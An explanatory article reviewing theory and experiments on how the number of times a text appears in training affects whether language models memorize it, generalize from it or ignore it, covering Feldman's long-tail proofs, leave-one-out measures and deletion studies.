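# How exposure counts shape whether models memorize, generalize from or ignore rare training examples

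## What it means to memorize, generalize from or ignore a training example

Language models learn from trillions of words of text, and some texts recur far more often than others. A famous speech may appear on thousands of web pages, while a private email posted by mistake appears on one. The exposure count of a text, fact or behaviour is the number of times it appears during training, including repeated passes over the same data. This count strongly affects whether the finished model retains the text word for word, something more general that the text illustrates, or nothing detectable.

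### How a model trains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program runs the model over real text and computes the loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. The program then shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same updates produce both memorization, such as storing the digits of a phone number, which lowers the loss on one sentence, and generalization, such as learning a rule of grammar, which lowers it on millions.

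Developers train language models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In pretraining, which supplies most of a model's knowledge, the largest of the six trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. Midtraining continued the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen documents. In post-training, the developers let the model attempt tasks, scored the outcomes and updated it towards the successful attempts, then trained it further on demonstrations. Other developers divide training differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 models used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and 45 billion in post-training.

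### Three outcomes for one text

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "Mara Quill's phone number is 555-0142" and the rule of conduct "An assistant that comes across a password reports it and does not use it." Each sentence may occur once, ten times or a thousand times.

The model has memorized the first sentence if it supplies the right digits after the opening words, and it has memorized the rule if it can finish that sentence word for word. It has generalized from the rule if training on it changes what the model does in a case the rule doesn't describe, such as finding an access key in a spreadsheet. A phone number offers less to generalize from, since nobody can work out another person's number from Quill's. The model may still learn to use the number outside the original sentence, for instance to answer "How do I ring Mara Quill?" It has ignored a text if, at the end of training,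 it behaves as if the text had never been in the training data. This includes a text that the model learned early in training and later forgot.

A model that sees the phone number once among trillions of tokens will most likely ignore it, but one that sees a thousand exact copies will probably recite it. How a model will treat the rule is harder to predict, because a model that can recite a rule may or may not act on it.

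Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the competing definitions, call the distinction between memorizing and generalizing somewhat artificial, though textbooks often present the two as opposites. If a dataset holds one photograph of a rare bird, storing that photograph may be what lets a model recognize the species in a new photograph. Usynin et al. also separate memorization from overfitting, the point in training at which performance on unseen data starts to get worse, since memorization usually begins earlier.

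### Two measures of memorization

Tests of verbatim memorization check whether a model can complete a training text exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly when given that prefix and always choosing the most probable next token. In the paper's experiments, the model had to produce the last 50 tokens of a passage, about 25 words. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a prefix of 32 tokens and a continuation of 32. These lengths are conventions, and the exact-match criterion is brittle. When Eichin and colleagues re-ran sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, 10 to 20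 per cent failed the test, probably because of small numerical differences between computing setups.

A model can also pass the test without having stored the passage. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on a different dataset, and it still completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40 per cent. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares how probable a continuation is after its own prefix with how probable it is after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely ending for many sentences, so a model that produces it need not have stored any one of them. By the paper's criterion, between 55 and 90 per cent of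 the sequences that the usual test labels as memorized are merely common. The figure depends on thresholds that the researchers choose, but the range is wide enough to make raw completion rates a poor guide to what a model has stored from a particular document. This problem does not affect Quill's number, because little except its own appearance in the data would make those seven digits likely.

Leave-one-out memorization is a comparison between models that trained with an example and models that trained without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for systems that attach a label to an input:

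mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] when A trains on S − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] when A trains on S without example i

Here A is the training procedure, S the dataset, h the resulting model, xᵢ the input of example i and yᵢ its label. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

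The two measures can move in opposite directions. The following numbers are invented, and "correct" means that the model completes Quill's phone number.

| Copies in the data | Correct with every copy in | Correct with one copy removed | Leave-one-out memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (learned) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 (ignored) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

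As the copies increase from one to a thousand, the model recites the number more reliably, but the leave-one-out score falls to zero because the model learns the number as well from 999 copies as from 1,000. The score in the last row is the same as in the row above, but here it is because the model failed to learn the number even when it was in the data. A leave-one-out score near zero is therefore ambiguous without the two probabilities used to calculate it.

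Both patterns occur in real measurements. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman's definition to language models, measuring the share of tokens predicted correctly instead of whether a label was correct. Removing one document at a time would have required separate training runs for every document, so they trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models trained on a given document with those that were not. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate (a copy that differs in a few words or in formatting), the memorization score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This is unsurprising given the design, because if an article has ten near-duplicates, a random quarter of the corpus misses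 all ten only about 6 per cent of the time, so nearly every model not trained on the article has trained on a near-duplicate. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, also scored low, because even the models trained on them did not learn them well.

The models in that experiment made 60 passes over their data, so the results for a document that occurs once in the corpus reflect 60 exposures, not one.

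The zero for a thousand copies also needs a qualification. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a family of similar records and tested whether adding the exact record had any further detectable effect. For image classifiers, it had almost none. For a language model fine-tuned on news articles, the exact text still shifted the loss enough to separate models trained with it from models trained without it, with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One more copy may therefore change the probabilities a model assigns to a text without changing what it recites. However, those families contained modest numbers of near-duplicates, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of a thousandth identical copy.

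Researchers choose a measure largely by how much compute it requires. Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small model once for each of the 50 sequences they examined, which isn't feasible for a model that takes months to train. Most figures for large models therefore concern verbatim memorization.

### The long tail

Much of the content in a model's training data is rare. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Tiwari and colleagues found the name "United States of America" about 500 times and "Starlicide", a bird poison, once. Researchers often describe this unevenness with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

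If photographs of ten bird species follow this pattern, the most common species accounts for 34 per cent of the photographs and the rarest for 3 per cent, but the five rarest together make up 22 per cent. The long tail consists of many rare kinds like these, which together make up a substantial share of the data. In a random sample of ten photographs, on average about three will be the only photograph of their species, and four or five species will not appear at all. Feldman calls a group of similar examples, such as photographs of one species from one angle, a subpopulation. An example that is alone in its subpopulation is a singleton.

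A bigger dataset still has singletons if the number of kinds grows with it. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons. He proved that under such distributions a learner has to memorize singletons to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

### What counts as an exposure

A thousand copies of Quill's sentence, at about 20 tokens each, total 20,000 tokens. That would be about three of every billion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining, or about 440 of every billion in its post-training. The exposure share, the fraction of all training tokens that the text makes up, therefore differs by a factor of 130 for the same exposure count.

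How well a model memorizes a text depends on the text's share of the training corpus as well as on how many times it appears. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training corpora between 0 and 256 times, and trained otherwise similar models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. At the same count, the models trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every task. Lowering a text's share by adding other data while its count stays fixed is called dilution. The comparison cannot completely isolate the effect of share, because a longer training run also puts more material between exposures. Timing also has an effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them.

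The exposure count also depends on whether one counts strings or ideas. An idea can repeat in different words, as when one document states the rule about passwords, another describes an assistant that found a login code and reported it, and a third shows the same conduct in a chat log. An idea may therefore have hundreds of exposures even though each sentence expressing it occurs only once. Software can count exact copies of a string, but repetitions of an idea are far harder to count.

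Repeating exact copies and repeating paraphrases have different effects. Wei and colleagues trained some models on exact copies of invented biographies and others on paraphrases. At high counts, the larger models trained on paraphrases revealed personal details more accurately than those trained on exact copies when given only a name. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on documents about made-up events and held other documents back. When the models trained on varied articles, the loss also fell for a time on the held-back documents, the usual sign of generalization. When they trained on terse lists of the same facts, they fitted the lists almost at once, but their answers to questions about the events improved least. There were also far fewer lists, so the models saw each one more often, and the experiment does not separate the effect of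 less variety from that of more repetition. Some of the gain from the articles was stylistic, because the models also improved on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training.

### Why the count is in dispute

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition is among the strongest influences on whether a model leaks private text. This finding gave developers a reason to deduplicate a corpus, or remove its repeated text, before training. Mara Quill benefits from having as few copies of her number as possible, but deduplication may make the rule about passwords harder to learn. If few documents show an assistant handling a stray password well, each one may matter, and a filter that compares strings can't separate useful copies from harmful ones. Feldman's analysis adds to the concern because it implies that limits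 on memorization reduce accuracy most for the rarest groups. But deduplication leaves most paraphrases in place, so a rule that appears in a hundred different stories would survive nearly intact. The loss would be serious only if demonstrations of good conduct recurred mainly as copies and the one remaining copy were too little for the model to learn from.

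## Proofs that rare examples must be memorized

Feldman proved that when data have a long tail, limits on memorization reduce accuracy, because a learner that does not fit mislabelled and atypical training images does worse on new images. The proof addresses a puzzle about image classifiers. Neural networks typically match the given labels of 95 to 100 per cent of their training images, even on tasks where they label only 50 to 80 per cent of new images correctly. Large training sets contain wrong labels and atypical images, so a classifier that fits nearly all of its training set must have memorized some labels that follow from no general pattern. On the usual view of overfitting, a well-tuned training procedure should not fit those images, because fitting each one makes the model more complicated with no apparent benefit.

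### Why a learner cannot skip the outliers

Feldman begins with a simple model with N kinds of example, where all examples of one kind share a label. A dataset consists of n random draws, and the learner (the training procedure) must then label another draw from the same source. The learner starts with a list of possible frequencies but has no information about which kind has which frequency. A kind's label is independent of its frequency.

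In one of Feldman's illustrations, each kind of example has one of two frequencies. There are 500 common kinds that each make up one in 1,000 of all examples, and 500,000 rare kinds that each make up one in a million. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, on average about 184 common kinds and about 500 rare kinds will appear exactly once. Storing the label of a common kind is worthwhile, since about one in every 1,000 new examples will be of that kind, but storing the label of a rare kind is practically worthless. A learner can't tell from the dataset which of these roughly 684 kinds are common, because each has appeared exactly once.

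With two possible labels, a learner that guesses the labels of singletons instead of storing them loses about 9 percentage points of accuracy. If it knew which 500 were outliers, it could skip them and lose only 0.025 points. Without knowing this, it can avoid the 9-point loss only by storing all 684 labels, including the useless ones.

### The bound and a worked example

The general theorem puts a price on each singleton that a learner gets wrong:

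expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a kind with frequency α appears exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the two-frequency example, about 27 per cent of singletons have frequency 1/1,000 and the rest have frequencies near zero, so τ₁ is about 0.27/1,000.

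Because labels and frequencies are independent, a kind's expected frequency given the dataset depends only on how often the kind has appeared in it. Mislabeling a kind that appeared once therefore adds τ₁ to the expected error. The best learner repeats the observed label for every kind in the dataset and gives the most probable label for every other kind.

For a Zipf distribution over 50,000 kinds and a dataset of 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that τ₁ is about 0.47/n, or roughly one in 106,000. Failing to fit one singleton therefore raises the error by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. But there are about 8,500 singletons, 17 per cent of the dataset. With ten possible labels, a learner that has stored none of them still guesses right a tenth of the time, so its error rises by 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error in this setting is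 about 15 per cent, all of it from kinds that never appeared in the dataset, so ignoring the singletons increases the error by nearly half. With two labels, ignoring them adds 4 points to a minimum error of 8.5 per cent.

The theorem has a similar term for kinds that appeared twice, three times and so on. In the Zipf example, a wrong label on a kind that appeared twice raises the expected error by about 1.1/n, more than double the increase for a singleton. The learner has to get that label right, but either example can supply it, so neither has to be memorized in the leave-one-out sense. In this model, only singletons have to be memorized.

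Feldman also proves that if every kind is either much more common or much rarer than 1/n, a learner can ignore singletons with almost no increase in error, even if the dataset contains many of them. But a Zipf distribution with at least as many kinds as examples has kinds with frequencies near 1/n, however large n is. In a corpus of a million documents, these are the topics that account for about one document in a million, and in a corpus of a billion, about one in a billion.

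The same argument covers wrong labels. A learner should still store a singleton's label if it is more likely to be right than any alternative, and the error added by not storing it is proportional to how much more likely that label is. When a group has many examples, the others reveal the right label, and storing a wrong one can do harm.

To compare the effect of a limit on memorization across groups, Feldman works out what happens with ten labels and Zipf frequencies when no example may have a leave-one-out score above 0.5:

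| Kinds | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a developer trains one model on a large group like the first row and a small group like the second, the small group loses more than twice as much accuracy from the limit as the large group does. The same happens to a group that is as large as the first but more varied, as in the third row. Differential privacy imposes a limit of this kind.

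### Tasks that require storing whole examples

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks a near-optimal learner has to store much of the content of its examples, not only their labels. A label chosen from ten options takes about 3.3 bits to store, while a photograph or a page of text takes thousands or millions.

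One of their tasks simplifies language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits, which the learner never sees in full. A training example gives the subpopulation's name, a prefix of its string cut off at a random point, and the next bit as the label. Noise flips some of the bits. At test time, the model receives a subpopulation's name and a new prefix of random length, and has to predict the next bit.

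Suppose the dataset has a single example from subpopulation 12, and it is 600 bits long. A test prompt from subpopulation 12 might stop after 40 bits, and the model must then predict the 41st, or it might stop after 400, and the model must predict the 401st. The bits are random, so none can be worked out from the others, and where the prompt will stop isn't known during training. A model that does well wherever the prompt stops must therefore store nearly all 600 bits. If the prompt is longer than 600 bits, the example doesn't help and every model has to guess.

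Brown and colleagues prove this by treating the task as a game between two players. The first sees the training example and sends a message, which represents the trained model. The second sees only the message and the test prompt, and must answer the prompt. If the second player nearly always answers as well as possible, the message must contain almost all the information in the example.

Noise flips some of the 600 bits. The flipped bits don't help predict the reference string, but the model cannot distinguish them from the correct bits, so it has to store them too. If noise flips one bit in twenty, about 0.29 of every bit stored is information about where the errors are.

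The main theorem covers this irrelevant information. Let X be the dataset of n examples with d bits each, M the trained model and P the true source of the data, including every reference string. Then for any learner whose error is within a small constant of the lowest achievable,

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The left side is the number of bits that someone who knew the source perfectly would learn about the dataset by inspecting the model, so it excludes what the model has learned about the source itself. The right side means at least some fixed fraction of nd, however large n and d become. In the next-symbol task, the best learners store essentially everything about their singletons. When there are as many equally common subpopulations as examples, singletons make up about 37 per cent of the dataset.

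Brown and colleagues show that, for some tasks, someone who knew the source could write down a near-optimal model whose size grows only with the logarithm of d. The learner needs a much larger model because one example per subpopulation isn't enough to separate the useful details from the useless ones.

### How the requirement falls with more examples

Brown and colleagues' bound depends on singletons. If there are N equally common subpopulations and the dataset grows from N examples to about N log N, the singletons almost certainly disappear and the bound becomes trivial. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyzes what a learner has to store when it has several examples of the same subpopulation.

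In their simplest problem, each example is a list of d numbers. Members of a group share a faint common pattern under heavy noise, and everything else is pure noise. The learner receives n members and must then tell new members from non-members. The pattern is just strong enough for one example to suffice. They prove that any learner that does appreciably better than guessing must store at least on the order of

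d / n

bits about its particular examples, beyond what it stores about the pattern. Ten examples thus reduce the minimum to about a tenth of what one example requires.

This is because each number in the list is only a weak clue. With one example, the learner has to compare a new item with the old one across nearly all d numbers before the resemblance stands out from the noise. With n examples, it can average them, which cancels part of the noise and makes each number a better clue, so it needs fewer numbers. Feldman and colleagues describe an algorithm that averages the examples, keeps roughly the first d/n numbers and discards the rest. For up to about √d examples, it stores little more than the proven minimum.

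The proof that no algorithm can do much better uses a result from information theory called a strong data processing inequality. A new member of the group is only weakly related to the training examples, so any summary of those examples contains at most about n/d times as much information about the new member as about the examples. Classifying the new member accurately requires a fixed amount of information about it, so the summary must contain at least about d/n times that amount about the examples.

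The required memorization falls faster in another problem, where the members of a group agree exactly on a small set of yes-or-no features and are random on the rest. It falls as d/2²ⁿ, a factor of four with each additional example, as long as n is small compared with log d. The decline is faster because each new example disagrees with the earlier ones on about half of the irrelevant features that had matched by chance, so the learner can rule those out.

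Feldman and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of many groups, where each group's contribution to the total depends on how many examples it has. With k equally common groups and about k log k examples, almost no group has only one example, but the learner must still store on the order of nd bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Having a handful of examples from every group therefore does not remove the need to memorize, at least for groups with the slower rate.

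This is the theory's closest statement about exposure counts, but n is the number of fresh examples, not copies. An identical copy adds no new noise to average out, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that repeating a text reduces what a model must store about it. A hundred different stories in which an assistant finds a password and reports it would come close to n = 100, while a hundred copies of one story would still be n = 1. Paraphrases fall somewhere between, because they vary the wording but usually keep the original's names and events.

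The falling requirement also doesn't protect a private fact that recurs. If Mara Quill's phone number appears in fifty different documents, then under the theorem the number counts as knowledge of the pattern they share, and only the differences between the documents count as excess memorization. A model could memorize little that is specific to any one document and still reveal the number.

### Combining rare features in new cases

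In Feldman's theorem, the benefit of memorizing a singleton depends on how often examples of its kind appear again. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that the benefit can be larger, because a model may combine two rare things it memorized separately.

Their theoretical model is like working out prices from grocery bills that list the items and the total but no individual prices. Bread and milk appear on many bills, so the learner can work out what they cost. Saffron appears on only one bill, along with bread and milk, so the learner can find its price by subtracting theirs from the total. Truffles appear on one other bill, and the learner can find their price the same way. The learner can then predict the total for a bill with both saffron and truffles, although no such bill was in the data.

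Zhou and colleagues model the output as a weighted sum of features, and the learner has to recover the weights. There are many more features than examples, and the features' frequencies fall off steeply. Of the solutions that fit the data best, they analyse the one with the smallest weights. Without noise, this solution recovers the weights of all common features and of most rare features that appear in the data, including many that appear once. With noise, its error on a new combination of t features, each seen once, grows roughly in proportion to t and to the variance of the noise.

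The argument works because most examples contain at most one rare feature. If saffron and truffles appeared only on the same bill, the learner could work out their combined price but not the price of each. The model can also combine features by design because it is a weighted sum, whereas a neural network may or may not learn to do this.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on small image networks that had to predict the sum of the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but the researchers also assigned values from 0 to 9 to ten images of unfamiliar characters and put each into the training data once. The test inputs contained two of these ten images together, which had never happened in training. A network that processed the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18. A strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting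 the training data so closely, raised its test loss to 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty.

The mixing network fitted its training data almost perfectly, so memorization alone was not enough. The result for the penalty is harder to interpret, because a strong penalty can harm a network in ways unrelated to rare examples. The test also reused the training images, so it shows that the network could recombine stored items but not that it could recognize a new drawing of the same character. Each rare image occurred once in the dataset, but reaching such a low training loss usually takes many passes, so the exposure count was probably much higher than one.

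### How well the assumptions fit real data

Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their result to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell which is which. The assumption fits phone numbers well, since Quill's number can't be inferred from a million other people's, but it fits rules of conduct poorly. A model that has been trained on thousands of texts about lost wallets, confidential letters and honest employees can infer a good deal about how to handle a stray password.

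Feldman's theorem applies even when similar subpopulations tend to share a label, but it requires memorization only where the learner can't infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data. A learner that would be right only one time in ten without the example needs a leave-one-out score of 0.9 to fit the label with certainty, while one that would be right anyway doesn't need to memorize anything. The bound can still apply when the label follows from a simple rule, if that rule is too hard for the training procedure to find. Whether a model has to memorize a given demonstration of good conduct therefore depends on what else is in the corpus and how well the model generalizes from it, neither of which can be determined from the exposure count.

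The proof that fitting an example improves accuracy on new ones needs a further assumption, which Feldman calls coupling. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so storing the label of one helps only if it changes the model's answers for similar photographs. Without coupling the theorem would fail, because one could alter any classifier to give wrong answers only on its training images without affecting its accuracy on new ones. Leaving a singleton unfitted increases the error on new examples by τ₁ multiplied by the strength of the coupling, which ranges from 0 to 1. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example has a coupling of 1 if the groups are well separated. For neural networks, Feldman argues only that coupling is likely. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with the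 theory, in which an image classifier trained with memorization suppressed failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training examples.

The rule about passwords depends most on the coupling assumption. If a model memorizes a story about a stray password but doesn't act on it in other cases, coupling is close to zero, and memorizing the story hasn't improved the model's behavior.

The theorems also measure accuracy as an average over new examples from the same source as the training data. In the Zipf example, a learner could mislabel about 1,060 of the 8,500 singletons and still come within one percentage point of the lowest achievable error. The theorem doesn't determine which ones, so no particular example has to be memorized. The average also weighs each kind of case by its frequency, so an assistant's conduct in a one-in-a-million emergency counts for a millionth of its accuracy, however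 much damage a mistake would do. Deduplication also means that frequencies in the training data no longer match those in use. A text with 500 copies and a text with one copy both become singletons, though users may ask about the first far more often.

Another criticism concerns what belongs in the tail. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that existing theory doesn't separate unusual but valid examples from errors, although a developer would want to keep the valid examples and suppress the errors. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines tail examples by how atypical they are and treats their low frequency as a consequence. Feldman deliberately groups rare valid examples with errors because his argument depends on a learner that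 can't tell them apart. A developer who can separate them before training has information that the theorem assumes the learner lacks, and so doesn't need to let the model store the errors.

### Stored information and recited text

None of these theorems shows that a language model must be able to reproduce its training texts. Feldman's result is about labels. A classifier that has stored the label "heron" for one odd photograph can't reproduce the photograph, and the theorem doesn't require it to store anything else about the image.

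The result for whole examples comes closer. In the next-symbol task, a near-optimal model will continue a singleton's string if someone prompts it one bit at a time, because the training example is its only guide to what comes next. But exact recall is the only way to do well on that task, since each subpopulation has a single random string. Ordinary sentences have many reasonable continuations, and much of what a model needs to predict them is grammar and general knowledge common to millions of texts.

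Brown and colleagues say that their bounds on what a model must contain don't directly settle whether someone with limited computing power could recover the training data from it. They tested this on synthetic data from a second task, in which each class has a few fixed features and many random ones. By querying simple classifiers and neural networks, they recovered more than 97 per cent of the singletons' bits on average. Those were small models trained on data built to require memorization, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to a language model trained on trillions of tokens. Feldman and colleagues say that measures based on extracting text can change greatly with minor changes to the training algorithm, whereas their bounds hold for any algorithm.

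They link their theory to language models by analogy. A language model also classifies inputs, with the next token as the class, and represents passages with similar meanings as nearby points, so its data look like a mixture of clusters with a long tail. Language models therefore plausibly face the same trade-off, but the analogy doesn't establish how many bits a real model has to store about a real document. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites later work as a reason not to overgeneralize the claim that memorization is necessary.

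Finally, every bound applies only if the learner comes close to the lowest achievable error. A model with too little capacity to hold the required information won't. The theorems quantify the extra error, but they don't predict whether the model will fail to memorize Quill's phone number, the story about the password or something else.

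## Experiments that remove or suppress memorized examples

One way to test Feldman's theory on real data is to find the examples that a model memorizes, delete them, retrain the model and see how much worse it does on new examples. Measuring leave-one-out memorization directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead compared models trained on random subsets of the data. Zhang and colleagues later did the same for text. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small images in 100 classes. They trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the images.

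### Deleting memorized images

About 32 per cent of ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorized images included mislabelled and unrecognizable ones, which a model should do better without, so the useful ones must have outweighed them. However, deleting an image removes everything a model could have learned from it, not only what it memorized. For example, a photograph of a heron taken from an odd angle may teach a model about herons in general, so deleting it could reduce accuracy for a reason that has little to do with memorization.

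The deleted group probably also contained images that were not singletons. Suppose an image has one close twin, and nothing else in the dataset helps a model predict its label. In the full dataset, its leave-one-out score would be near zero, because a model could learn the label from the twin. But a random 70 per cent of the dataset omits the twin 30 per cent of the time, which gives the image a score of about 0.3, just enough for deletion.

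Feldman and Zhang searched for memorized training images that each raised a model's accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images, involving 888 test images, or nearly 9 per cent of the test set. Of those 888, 774 were paired with only one training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with a single training example. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the dataset, lowered test accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test images, where accuracy dropped from 72 to 45 per cent. Some of this concentration was expected because Feldman and Zhang had chosen the training images for their estimated effect on those test images, but retraining without them confirmed that the effect was not just noise in the estimates.

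ImageNet had 1,641 pairs, which involved about 3 per cent of its test images. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit, had only 35.

Part of the benefit of memorization comes from flaws in the datasets. When one training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of these were similar pictures from different sources. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports that suppressing memorization did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 where new images replaced the duplicated test images.

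### From images to text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, ran deletion tests on three text-classification tasks using DistilBERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier. They scored each training example for memorization with influence functions. These estimate, from one trained model, how the probability of the example's correct label would change if the example counted for slightly less in training. On 6,920 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, deleting the 30 per cent with the highest scores reduced accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 per cent. The difference is about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences. Deleting memorized examples also reduced accuracy more than random deletion on the other two tasks, sorting questions by topic and judging whether one sentence implies another.

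The memorized reviews were atypical. In the most memorized negative reviews, 36 per cent of the phrases were positive, compared with 23 per cent in negative reviews overall. Many praised some part of a film before criticizing it overall. In the implication task, one of the most memorized examples required the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, a word pair that occurred only twice in the fine-tuning data. But DistilBERT had already trained on a large amount of general text, so counts from the fine-tuning data are a poor guide to its total exposure.

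All of these experiments used classifiers. The closest evidence for models that predict the next token comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained 400 small models per text collection, each on a random quarter of the data. They used these models to compute a leave-one-out score, which they call counterfactual memorization, and to measure how much training on one document improved predictions on another. They did not delete the memorized documents and retrain.

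The largest effects were between nearly identical texts. Training on a news article raised a model's accuracy on a held-out copy that differed only in its web address by 38 percentage points. For two articles about the same recall of turkey meat, the gain was less than 4 points. So storing an article mostly helped these models predict more copies of it. This only weakly supports the idea that memorizing rare texts helps with new ones, but the test was narrow. Next-token accuracy favors shared wording, and a model that had learned a fact from one article might gain little on a differently worded article about the same fact. The models had only about 112 million parameters, and Zhang et al. suspect that more capable ones would show influence between documents that share a meaning but no wording.

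Since each model trained on only a quarter of the data, a document with one near-duplicate can keep about three-quarters of the memorization score it would have without duplicates, and a document with five can keep about a quarter. A high score therefore indicates that a document has few copies, though it may still have some. Pages written from a common template had little individual influence on similar pages, because many other training documents supplied the same information.

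A high score doesn't mean that a document is useful, either. Flattened tables, multilingual passages and text in capital letters scored highest. Documents scoring above 0.4 tended to influence other texts less than those just below that score.

### Penalizing memorization during training

Researchers can also leave the examples in the data and change the training so that the model memorizes less. The 2026 study of random label prediction heads gave every training image an arbitrary extra label. ImageNet images received one of 100,000 possible labels, each shared by about a dozen unrelated images. An added output layer, the head, predicts the extra label from the network's internal representation of the image. Since the label has nothing to do with what the picture shows, the head can succeed only if the representation still identifies individual images. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier,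 it got about 70 per cent of the labels right. The researchers then added a penalty that changes the rest of the network so that the head fails.

On ImageNet, the best penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has about 500 images per class compared with roughly 1,300 in ImageNet, even weak penalties lowered accuracy. Two further experiments suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. When the researchers trained on part of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if that part was large. When they added wrong labels to the full dataset, the penalty helped substantially.

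The test closest to Feldman's theory used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while some larger classes did better and others did worse. This fits the theory's claim that a learner with few examples can't separate useful details from useless ones. However, the penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet, so the failure below 80 images may be due as much to the penalty's strength as to the size of the classes.

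It is also unclear how completely the penalty stopped memorization. When the researchers applied it to the last of the network's twelve layers, heads attached to several earlier layers became better at predicting the random labels. The penalty did suppress memorization at the last layer, since a fresh head trained on the finished network predicted only about 15 per cent of the random labels correctly.

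The random-label measure barely correlates with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100 (r = 0.08). A network may store details that identify an image even when the image's leave-one-out score is low because the training set contains a near-duplicate. The penalty therefore suppresses much more than the leave-one-out memorization in Feldman's theorem, and the failure on small classes doesn't show that those classes needed leave-one-out memorization in particular.

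### Memorized exceptions and false shortcuts

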